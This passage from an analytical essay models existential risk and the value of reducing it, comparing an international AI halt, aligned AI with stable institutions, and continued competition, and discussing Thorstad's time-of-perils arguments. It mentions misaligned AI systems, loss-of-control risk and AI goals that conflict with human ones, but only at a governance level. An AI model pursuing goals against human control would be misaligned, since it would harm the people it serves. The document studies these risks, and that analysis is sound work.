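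Large numbers of guards would not help if they all had the same flaw. A trillion copies of a misaligned system would fail together, as Sandberg and Armstrong's backup copies would if a single danger could destroy them all. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who have studied how humanity might survive AI, question whether people can rely on alignment at all, partly because they worry that AI systems will form goals that conflict with human ones. Governments could reduce the danger by using systems of different designs that check one another, but some of the old danger of war would return if rival states controlled the different designs.

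### Whether a safe condition can be permanent

Shulman's last reason is that technology could make policies stable. He expects the world to keep changing until it reaches a stable state, and then to stay there. AI makes this more plausible because computers can copy goals exactly and check the copies for errors, while human institutions change as their members die. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Shulman have argued that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve a set of values and competently pursue them for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. This is called *lock-in*.

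The claim remains hard to test. Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* lists lock-in among the weakest parts of its author's case that this century could shape the very distant future, and calls the original discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". An institution that resists every internal change might still fail because of a war, a design error or something its builders didn't foresee.

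*Extinction risk and longtermism* claims only that there is perhaps a 5 or 10 percent chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival, such as a benign AI with a permanent advantage over its competitors. That chance may be a reason to care about the distant future, but it is far too low to justify declaring an emergency over.

Shulman's reasoning also doesn't show that the stable condition will be good. Extinction is stable, and so is a dictatorship that nobody can overthrow. Suppose each year there is a 1 percent chance of extinction, a 1 percent chance of a permanent dictatorship, and a 3 percent chance of a permanently safe and free society. As in Hellman's model, the chance of reaching each outcome first is its share of the 5 percent total, so the free society has a 60 percent chance and the other two have 20 percent each.

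### When permanent control is the catastrophe

A dictatorship of that kind would itself be an existential catastrophe if it permanently destroyed humanity's prospects. In the example, someone who counted only extinction would report an 80 percent chance of lasting safety, even though the total risk of existential catastrophe is 40 percent. They would also conclude that the dictatorship met both standards, because the yearly risk of extinction under it was close to zero. But a hazard rate describes the danger to people who have so far avoided a catastrophe, and under the dictatorship the catastrophe has already happened.

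The essay on interstellar travel shows how easily a plan for near-zero risk can lead in this direction. To prevent disasters that could destroy a galaxy, its author wants a system of government that nobody can overthrow or avoid, and that can observe every activity that might lead to such a disaster and stop anyone from causing one. The author concedes that this has "very authoritarian vibes" and hopes that a long reflection beforehand would find a way to reconcile it with freedom.

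Suppose a global authority would eliminate an existential risk of 0.1 percent a year but had a 20 percent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny. Setting it up would add 0.223 to cumulative risk, as much as living with the original risk for 223 years. Over a shorter period, people would be safer without the authority, and they might find a better solution in the meantime.

A more limited authority could avoid much of the problem. An agency that inspected only AI chips and weapons laboratories would need far less power than one that watched everybody, and governments could keep the right to abolish it, though that right would create some risk. If there were a 1 percent chance every 25 years that governments abolished the agency, and a 10 percent chance that its abolition led to a catastrophe before they restored it, the annual risk would be about 1 in 25,000, or about 4 percent over a thousand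 years. For people who only need a few safe centuries to think, as in MIRI's sequence, this risk would be small compared with the benefit of being able to correct a mistake. The arrangement would still not meet the falling-risk standard unless abolition became steadily less likely or less dangerous.

### An international halt

Which of these protections people can use depends on how they govern AI. Barnett and Scher, who favour building the means to halt AI development worldwide, rate the dangers of four possible scenarios:

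| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US government project to control AI | High | Low | High | High |
| Competing companies with light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries threaten to sabotage rivals' AI | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are the researchers' own judgments, and they don't measure how long each scenario would last. The main uncertainty about a halt is how long it would hold. A halt with a constant 1 percent chance of breaking down each year would have a 37 percent chance of lasting a century. To have a 90 percent chance of lasting 50 years, it would need an annual chance of breaking down of about 0.2 percent.

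A breakdown is not the same as a catastrophe. Governments might discover a secret project and stop it, or a country might leave the agreement and then return. If each breakdown carried a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, and governments restored the halt whenever they survived one, the hazard rate would be 0.1 percent a year. This would be low enough for a 10 percent total risk over a century. If each breakdown carried a 50 percent chance, the rate would be 0.5 percent, and the total risk over a century would be 39 percent. (Both figures leave out any risk from the AI systems that already exist.)

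A halt could therefore meet the safe-state standard if breakdowns were rare and governments could usually contain them. It can't meet the falling-risk standard while the breakdown rate and the danger of each breakdown stay constant, and they may even rise. Inspectors can find large AI projects today because training the most advanced models takes many thousands of specialised chips, but better methods could reduce the number needed. Barnett and Scher call a halt "not a complete strategy". They intend it to last only until researchers can justify confidence that development is safe, which might take decades, and its long-run success depends on what people do during that time.

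### Aligned AI with stable institutions

Aligned AI with stable institutions could meet both standards, but people have to survive the transition first. Suppose the transition carries a 10 percent risk. Afterwards, the annual risk starts at 0.1 percent and falls by 5 percent of its value each year as AI systems help to build defences and prevent wars. The risk over all the years after the transition then adds up to about 2 percent. The total risk is about 12 percent, most of it from the transition.

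The rate would probably stop falling at some point. If it stopped at Shulman's one in a million per century, the world would not literally meet the falling-risk standard, but the risk from then on would total only 1 percent over a million years. In practice, this would satisfy someone who wanted the risk to keep falling.

This route requires the first powerful systems to be aligned and to keep their successors aligned. It also requires the institutions that control them to be strong enough to stop rivals without becoming a permanent tyranny. If there were also a 10 percent chance of such a tyranny, the total risk would rise from 12 to about 21 percent. The route would be particularly dangerous if a single country raced to build the system and impose its rule, which is why Barnett and Scher rate the US project as high risk for loss of control, war and harmful lock-in.

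### Continued competition with better safeguards

If companies and countries go on competing, the outcome depends on whether safeguards improve faster than the dangers grow. Suppose the hazard rate starts at 0.5 percent a year. If new capabilities raise it by 2 percent a year and better safeguards lower it by 3 percent, it falls by about 1 percent a year. It would take about 155 years to reach 1 in 950 a year, the highest constant rate that keeps the risk over a century to 10 percent. The total risk of catastrophe over those 155 years would be 33 percent.

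If capabilities and safeguards improve at the same pace, the rate never falls. If capabilities improve slightly faster, the rate rises until catastrophe is practically certain. Competition could therefore meet the falling-risk standard eventually, but only if safeguards kept improving faster than capabilities through every new generation of AI. Barnett and Scher say they have seen no credible account of how lightly regulated competition could remain stable in the long run. They expect governments to intervene as AI becomes more important to military power, and they expect companies to release highly capable models that anyone can misuse. The best hope for lightly regulated competition is that competitors slow down when the danger becomes obvious, as the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model sometimes do.

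The illustrative rates give these results, with the 10 percent transition risk included for aligned AI:

| Arrangement | Total risk over 100 years | Over 1,000 years | Safe-state standard | Falling-risk standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt, restored after each breakdown | 10 percent | 63 percent | Met at once | Not met |
| Aligned AI with stable institutions | 12 percent | 12 percent | Met after the transition | Met after the transition |
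| Competition, safeguards improve faster | 27 percent | 39 percent | Met after about 155 years | Met after about 155 years |
| Competition, safeguards only keep pace | 39 percent | 99 percent | Not met | Not met |
| Competition, safeguards fall slightly behind | 58 percent | practically certain | Not met | Not met |

With these numbers, a halt is safer than an immediate transition to aligned AI for about the first 125 years and more dangerous after that. People could also use a halt to prepare for the transition. If a 50-year halt gave researchers time to reduce the risk of the transition from 10 percent to 2 percent, the total risk over all time would be about 9 percent, including the risk of breakdowns during the halt. If the research achieved nothing, the halt would raise the total risk from 12 percent to 16 percent.

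## How the end of the dangerous period affects the value of reducing risk now

People who survive a dangerous period gain the future that follows it. If that future will probably last a few thousand years, reducing the danger is worth far less than if it will probably last a billion. The choice of standard therefore affects how much effort existential risk deserves compared with problems such as poverty, and whether people should work on surviving the next few decades or on making the centuries after them safer.

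### If the risk never changes

*High risk, low reward* develops a simple model that comes from Ord. Every century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and every century carries the same risk, r. The model treats all existential catastrophes as extinction, so nothing that happens after one has any value. The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)^i, and the expected value of the future is

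v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20 percent a century, the future is worth four centuries like this one. At 0.1 percent it is worth 999.

Suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leave later risks as they were. Their chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Survivors get this century, worth v, and the future after it, worth v(1 − r)/r, which together come to v/r. The gain is

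f × r × v/r = fv

The value of reducing the risk by a given fraction doesn't depend on how high the risk is. Halving it is worth half a century whether it starts at 20 percent or 2 percent. When the risk is high, the same fractional reduction prevents more catastrophes, but each of them would have cut off a shorter future.

Thorstad uses this result against people who think both that existential risk is very high and that reducing it has astronomical value. In the simple model, even eliminating this century's risk is worth only v, the value of one century. The higher the risk, the less it is worth to remove one percentage point of it, which is worth 0.05v when the risk is 20 percent and 0.5v when it is 2 percent.

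Even a fraction of the value of a century is a great deal. With eight billion people alive, cutting a 20 percent extinction risk by a tenth, to 18 percent, prevents 160 million expected deaths. Thorstad accepts that some work on existential risk may be worth doing for the sake of people alive today. He disputes the claim that the distant future makes this work vastly more important than everything else.

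Reducing risk now is worth more if later centuries are more valuable, but the gain is much larger for optimists, who think the risk is low. If the risk is 20 percent a century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.5v when the value of a century grows in proportion to time, 4.5v when it grows with the square of time, and 60.5v when it grows with the cube. If the risk is 0.2 percent, the first two figures rise to 50v and 49,950v. Cutting a 20 percent risk by a tenth in every future century, without any growth in value, is worth only 0.56v, because people would still face a risk of 18 percent a century for ever.

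### Adding a time of perils

Thorstad finds only one good way to combine a high present risk with an astronomical value for reducing it, which is the time of perils hypothesis. In his version, the risk is r for N centuries and then drops to a constant post-peril risk, p. A safe future is worth V = v(1 − p)/p, and cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × V

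The first part is the gain during the dangerous centuries, which cannot exceed fv. The second part is the increase in the chance of reaching safety multiplied by V, the value of the safe future. If there are two dangerous centuries with a 20 percent risk in each, cutting this century's risk by a tenth, to 18 percent, raises the chance of reaching safety from 64 percent to 65.6 percent, so the second part is 1.6 percent of V.

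Thorstad gives these values for a 10 percent cut from a risk of 20 percent:

| Post-peril risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1 percent | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01 percent | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

(The paper's text attaches the figure of 160v to a post-peril risk of 0.1 percent, but its formula and table give 16v.)

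Reducing risk now is worth a lot only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20 percent chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who faces the same chance every day for a year. The first person has a 64 percent chance of surviving to live a long life, and good reason to improve that chance. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might as well enjoy the time left.

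A short time of perils also reverses the simple model's conclusion about pessimism. The factor r × (1 − r)^(N−1) is largest when r is 1/N. With two dangerous centuries, cutting a 20 percent risk by a tenth raises the chance of reaching safety about eight times as much as cutting a 2 percent risk by a tenth. With 50 dangerous centuries, it raises that chance only about 1/2,000 as much. If AI is a single dangerous transition that lasts a few years, N is effectively 1, and cutting the risk by a tenth is worth more the higher the risk is.

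### If the risk keeps falling afterwards

Thorstad's post-peril world meets only the safe-state standard, because its risk doesn't fall again after the first drop. Ord's schedule, in which risk starts at 1 percent a century and shrinks by a tenth each century, meets both the safe-state and falling-risk standards.

Thorstad doesn't put this schedule into his formula, but the calculation is simple if the future lasts at most a billion years, or ten million centuries. Humanity has a 90.46 percent chance of surviving nearly all of them, so V is about 9 million v. With two dangerous centuries beforehand, the 10 percent cut is worth

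0.016 × 9,046,000v ≈ 145,000v

This is about 90,000 times its value if the risk stays at 1 percent. The same method gives the value of the cut for other kinds of post-peril world, again with two dangerous centuries and a limit of a billion years:

| Risk per century after the perils | Value of the safe future | Value of a 10 percent cut now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent throughout | 99v | 1.6v |
| 1 percent, shrinking by a tenth each century to a floor of 0.01 percent | 9,100v | 146v |
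| 0.01 percent throughout | 9,999v | 160v |
| 1 in a million throughout | 1 million v | 16,000v |
| 1 percent divided by the century's number | 8.5 million v | 137,000v |
| 1 percent, shrinking by a tenth each century | 9 million v | 145,000v |

Adding a floor of 0.01 percent to Ord's schedule removes 99.9 percent of its value, although the two worlds are identical for the first 44 centuries. But a future can be very valuable without meeting the falling-risk standard. Shulman guesses that a constant risk of one in a million would remain, and a future with that risk is worth a hundred times as much as the best case in Thorstad's table. If the risk in each century is 1 percent divided by the century's number, catastrophe is eventually certain, but over a billion years that schedule is nearly as good as Ord's.

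The value of the cut in risk depends as much on how long the future could last as on the schedule. If the future could last only 10,000 years, the cut would be worth 1.5v under Ord's schedule and 1v if the risk stayed at 1 percent, so people who use that time span would have little reason to care which standard the world met.

A falling risk afterward can't make up for a long dangerous period. If Ord's schedule begins after 50 centuries at 20 percent risk per century, the cut is worth about 3.3v, because humanity has a 1 in 70,000 chance of surviving that long.

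### Years instead of centuries

Centuries are too coarse a unit for AI risk, which might rise and fall within a few years. In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, written for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Muñoz Morán (2023) rebuilt the model to use years instead. This version also lets the user choose how long a reduction in risk lasts. A new government might repeal a law limiting computing power for AI after only five years, while a shield against asteroids might work for thousands of years.

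In a worked example, the risk is 0.2229 percent a year for a century, which adds up to 20 percent, and 0.01 percent a year after that. If the universe lasts 10,000 years, halving the risk for the first five years is worth 28.6 years of a world like ours. The later risk of 0.01 percent a year is about 1 percent a century, the highest level in Thorstad's table.

Muñoz Morán combines four paths for risk with five for the value of each year, which makes 20 scenarios. The decaying risk follows the formula

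r(t) = r₀ × e^(−λt) + r∞

where λ (lambda) sets the speed of the fall and r∞ is the floor. This table gives the value of an action that reduces the yearly risk by one ten-thousandth of its level for five years, measured in time lived in a world like today's:

| Path of the risk | Every year equally valuable | Value grows with the cube of time |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 4.4 hours | 4 months |
| Decaying to a floor | 4.6 hours | 7 months |
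| One time of perils | 78 hours | 54,600 years |
| Two dangerous eras | 64 hours | 44,100 years |

With the model's default settings, the figures imply that the decaying risk lengthens humanity's expected future by only about 5 percent compared with a risk that stays at its starting level. A risk that falls too slowly or levels off too soon is hardly better than one that never falls. A sharp drop to a low constant rate is worth far more, although it meets only the safe-state standard.

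If an action reduces risk for five years, a second dangerous era, which Muñoz Morán calls another "great filter", lowers the action's value by a little under a fifth. If the reduction lasts 2,000 years, the second era raises the action's value, presumably because the same action protects people in both eras.

Longer-lasting reductions in risk are worth more, but with diminishing returns. In the time-of-perils scenario where every year is equally valuable, extending the reduction from five years to 50 makes it ten times as valuable, but extending it from 50 to 500 only a little more than doubles its value. Muñoz Morán suspects that few actions reduce risk for more than 50 years, because politics and technology change and because someone else might have done the same thing later.

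Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?* emphasises that reducing risk has finite value in all 20 scenarios, even in an endless universe, and astronomical value in only some of them. The proof of finite value assumes that the risk levels off above zero, and Muñoz Morán notes that it fails if the risk decays exponentially to zero. The finite results therefore depend on excluding worlds that meet the falling-risk standard. Finite values can also differ enormously. If someone gave a 1 percent chance to the time of perils with cubic growth and a 99 percent chance to a constant risk with cubic growth, nearly all the expected value of reducing risk would come from the time of perils scenario.

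### Whether a small probability is enough

The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell argues against Thorstad that even a 1 percent chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high on average. Showing that a lasting drop in risk is unlikely therefore isn't enough to show that reducing risk has a modest expected value.

The earlier figures show how strong this argument is. Suppose the world after two dangerous centuries has a 1 percent chance of following Ord's schedule and a 99 percent chance of a constant 1 percent risk. A 10 percent cut now is then worth

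0.01 × 145,000v + 0.99 × 1.6v ≈ 1,450v

Almost all of this total comes from the unlikely scenario, the falling schedule, for the same reason that the lowest possible interest rate dominates Weitzman's calculation. The falling schedule contributes more than half of the total unless its probability is below about 1 in 90,000.

In *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025), Thorstad replies that nobody is entitled to assume the 1 percent without an argument for it. Most of the countless dramatic claims about the distant future must have tiny probabilities because they contradict one another. The strong version of the time of perils combines the claims that the risk is 10 to 20 percent this century, that it will drop by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and that it will then stay low without exception for perhaps a billion years. Thorstad doesn't find it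 obvious that the probability of all this is close to 1 percent, or even to 1 in 100,000.

Someone who already believes the risk is high now still has three claims to assess. If each has a 10 percent chance given the ones before it, the chance of all three is 1 in 1,000, and a future as good as the one in Ord's schedule adds about 145v to the value of the cut. If each has only a 2 percent chance, that future adds 1.2v, less than the scenario with a constant risk does. So the disagreement is about how likely the claims are, and fairly small differences over each one can decide it.

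Thorstad also compares the argument to Pascal's wager, which recommends belief in God because the possible reward is infinite. Critics of the wager answer that one can just as easily imagine a god who punishes believers. Thorstad's own example is a future in which everyone must listen to Christmas carols forever. In a comment on the post, Yetter-Chappell replies that he had already excluded cases where opposite possibilities cancel out, and that the carols are not remotely as credible as a time of perils.

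He is right about the carols, but a more credible possibility on the other side is that people might survive the dangerous period and then live under a permanent tyranny. All of Muñoz Morán's scenarios assume that the future is good. If a billion good years and a billion equally bad ones were equally likely after the dangerous period, the two would cancel out, and the value of reducing risk would depend on the remaining, more modest scenarios.

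Repeated appeals to small probabilities also greatly reduce the estimated value of work to lower risk. Thorstad's strategy, which he calls "shedding zeroes", is to raise many separate doubts, each of which makes the work seem perhaps ten times less valuable. A cut in risk worth 145,000v loses its advantage after about five such reductions. Some defenders of the work start from as many as 10⁵² future people, which would allow for many more reductions, but so large a number needs its own argument.

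Some decision theories ignore very small probabilities, and the thresholds that Thorstad lists run from 1 in 100,000 down to 5 in 10¹⁶. Greaves and MacAskill argue that the chance of society's efforts succeeding is above any sensible threshold, since a billion dollars of well-aimed spending has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing an AI catastrophe. Thorstad replies that this chance must be multiplied by the probability that there is a time of perils and the probability that the assumed moral theory is right, and the product could fall below even a very low threshold.

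Yetter-Chappell's narrower criticism succeeds. The original paper called the arguments for the time of perils inconclusive, but inconclusive arguments can still justify giving it a probability of 1 or 10 percent. However, choosing a particular probability requires assessing the reasons for expecting the risk to fall, and experts' assessments vary widely.

Rethink Priorities quotes Shulman, who thinks civilization is more than 50 percent likely to reach a robust state. *Extinction risk and longtermism* cites the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who considers it overconfident to give humanity a very high or very low probability of surviving a billion years. If they are right, the case for reducing risk now doesn't depend on tiny probabilities.

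In a separate report, researchers at Rethink Priorities are much less confident about the version that relies on AI to end the dangerous period. They list 18 premises that the case may need, which concern the present danger, whether aligned AI could solve every other existential risk, whether the future would be good, and which moral theory is right. They do not give probabilities for the individual premises, but they consider a low probability reasonable for the whole case and say that people who act on it may have to rely on chances below 1 percent.

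If all 18 premises were necessary and each had a 90 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the whole case would have a 15 percent chance of being true. At 80 percent each, the chance would be 1.8 percent, and at 70 percent each, 0.16 percent. These figures are probably too low, because the researchers doubt that every premise is necessary. Even 0.16 percent is far above 1 in 90,000, so on these numbers the possibility of lasting safety would still dominate the calculation.

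### Whether a time of perils is a strange thing to expect

Thorstad considers it unusual for a high risk to soon become very low, and thinks that claiming it will requires strong evidence. One objection is that if the present risk is high, every alternative is unusual too. A risk of 20 percent a century is about 0.22 percent a year, at least 30 times the upper limit that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found for natural extinction. Anyone who accepts that the present risk is this high already believes that it has jumped. It can now either stay high until a catastrophe or fall again, and it isn't clear why staying high should be the default.

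Risks to individual people are often temporary. A dangerous infection greatly raises someone's chance of dying for a few weeks, and the chance falls if they recover. It is hard to think of anyone who keeps surviving a one in five chance of death in period after period.

This is a good reply to the claim that a time of perils is absurdly unlikely, but it supports only a mild version of the time of perils. A patient who recovers returns to roughly the old level of risk. If existential risk returned to 1 in 870,000 a year, the probable upper limit for natural extinction over the history of the genus *Homo*, the 10 percent cut would be worth about 139v. For the cut to be worth 145,000v, the risk would have to fall much further. The risk could also fall and then rise again with each new technology. We can't tell from general patterns which of these will happen, because that depends on what people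 can do about the particular technologies that create the danger.

Multiplying the average risk by the chance of lasting safety can overstate the value of reducing risk now. Suppose the world is equally likely to be fragile, with a risk of 38 percent in every century, or robust, with a risk of 2 percent this century and Ord's schedule afterwards. The average risk this century is 20 percent, and the chance that lasting safety is possible is 50 percent. Multiplying these averages gives a value of about 90,000v for a 10 percent cut in this century's risk. The correct value is about 9,000v, because nearly all of the danger is in the fragile world, where surviving this century gains people very little.

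With AI, the present risk could instead be higher in the world where lasting safety is possible, because the same powerful systems might cause the danger and later protect people from other dangers. If the risk is 38 percent in that world and 2 percent in the other, the cut is worth about 172,000v. Calculating the value of a cut therefore requires knowing how the present risk and the chance of lasting safety are related, as well as having an estimate of each.

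### Surviving the danger or improving what follows

We can use the same model to compare work on the present danger with work on the period after it. Suppose the risk is 20 percent a century for two centuries. Survivors then have a chance q of following Ord's schedule, and otherwise face a constant risk of 1 percent. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, to 18 percent, is worth about 145,000v × q. Raising q by one percentage point is worth about 58,000v, after accounting for the 64 percent chance that humanity survives both centuries.

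| Chance of lasting safety after the perils (q) | 10 percent cut in this century's risk | One more percentage point of q |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 7,200v | 58,000v |
| 40 percent | 58,000v | 58,000v |
| 90 percent | 130,000v | 58,000v |

Someone who thinks the safe state will probably become permanent without special effort should concentrate on reaching it. This is close to the view that aligned AI would end the dangerous period. Someone who expects the risk to stay low but constant should put more effort into making it fall, for example through treaties that can outlast the governments that sign them, or AI systems that can reliably align their successors.

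The break-even point of 40 percent assumes that the two improvements are equally difficult, and nobody knows whether they are. Work on the present danger produces results that people can check within their lifetimes. Raising q means influencing institutions centuries from now, and if Muñoz Morán is right that few actions reduce risk for more than 50 years, most attempts will fail. The best opportunities to raise q may be decisions that people must make during the dangerous period anyway, such as who controls the first superintelligent systems and whether anyone can later correct a mistake.
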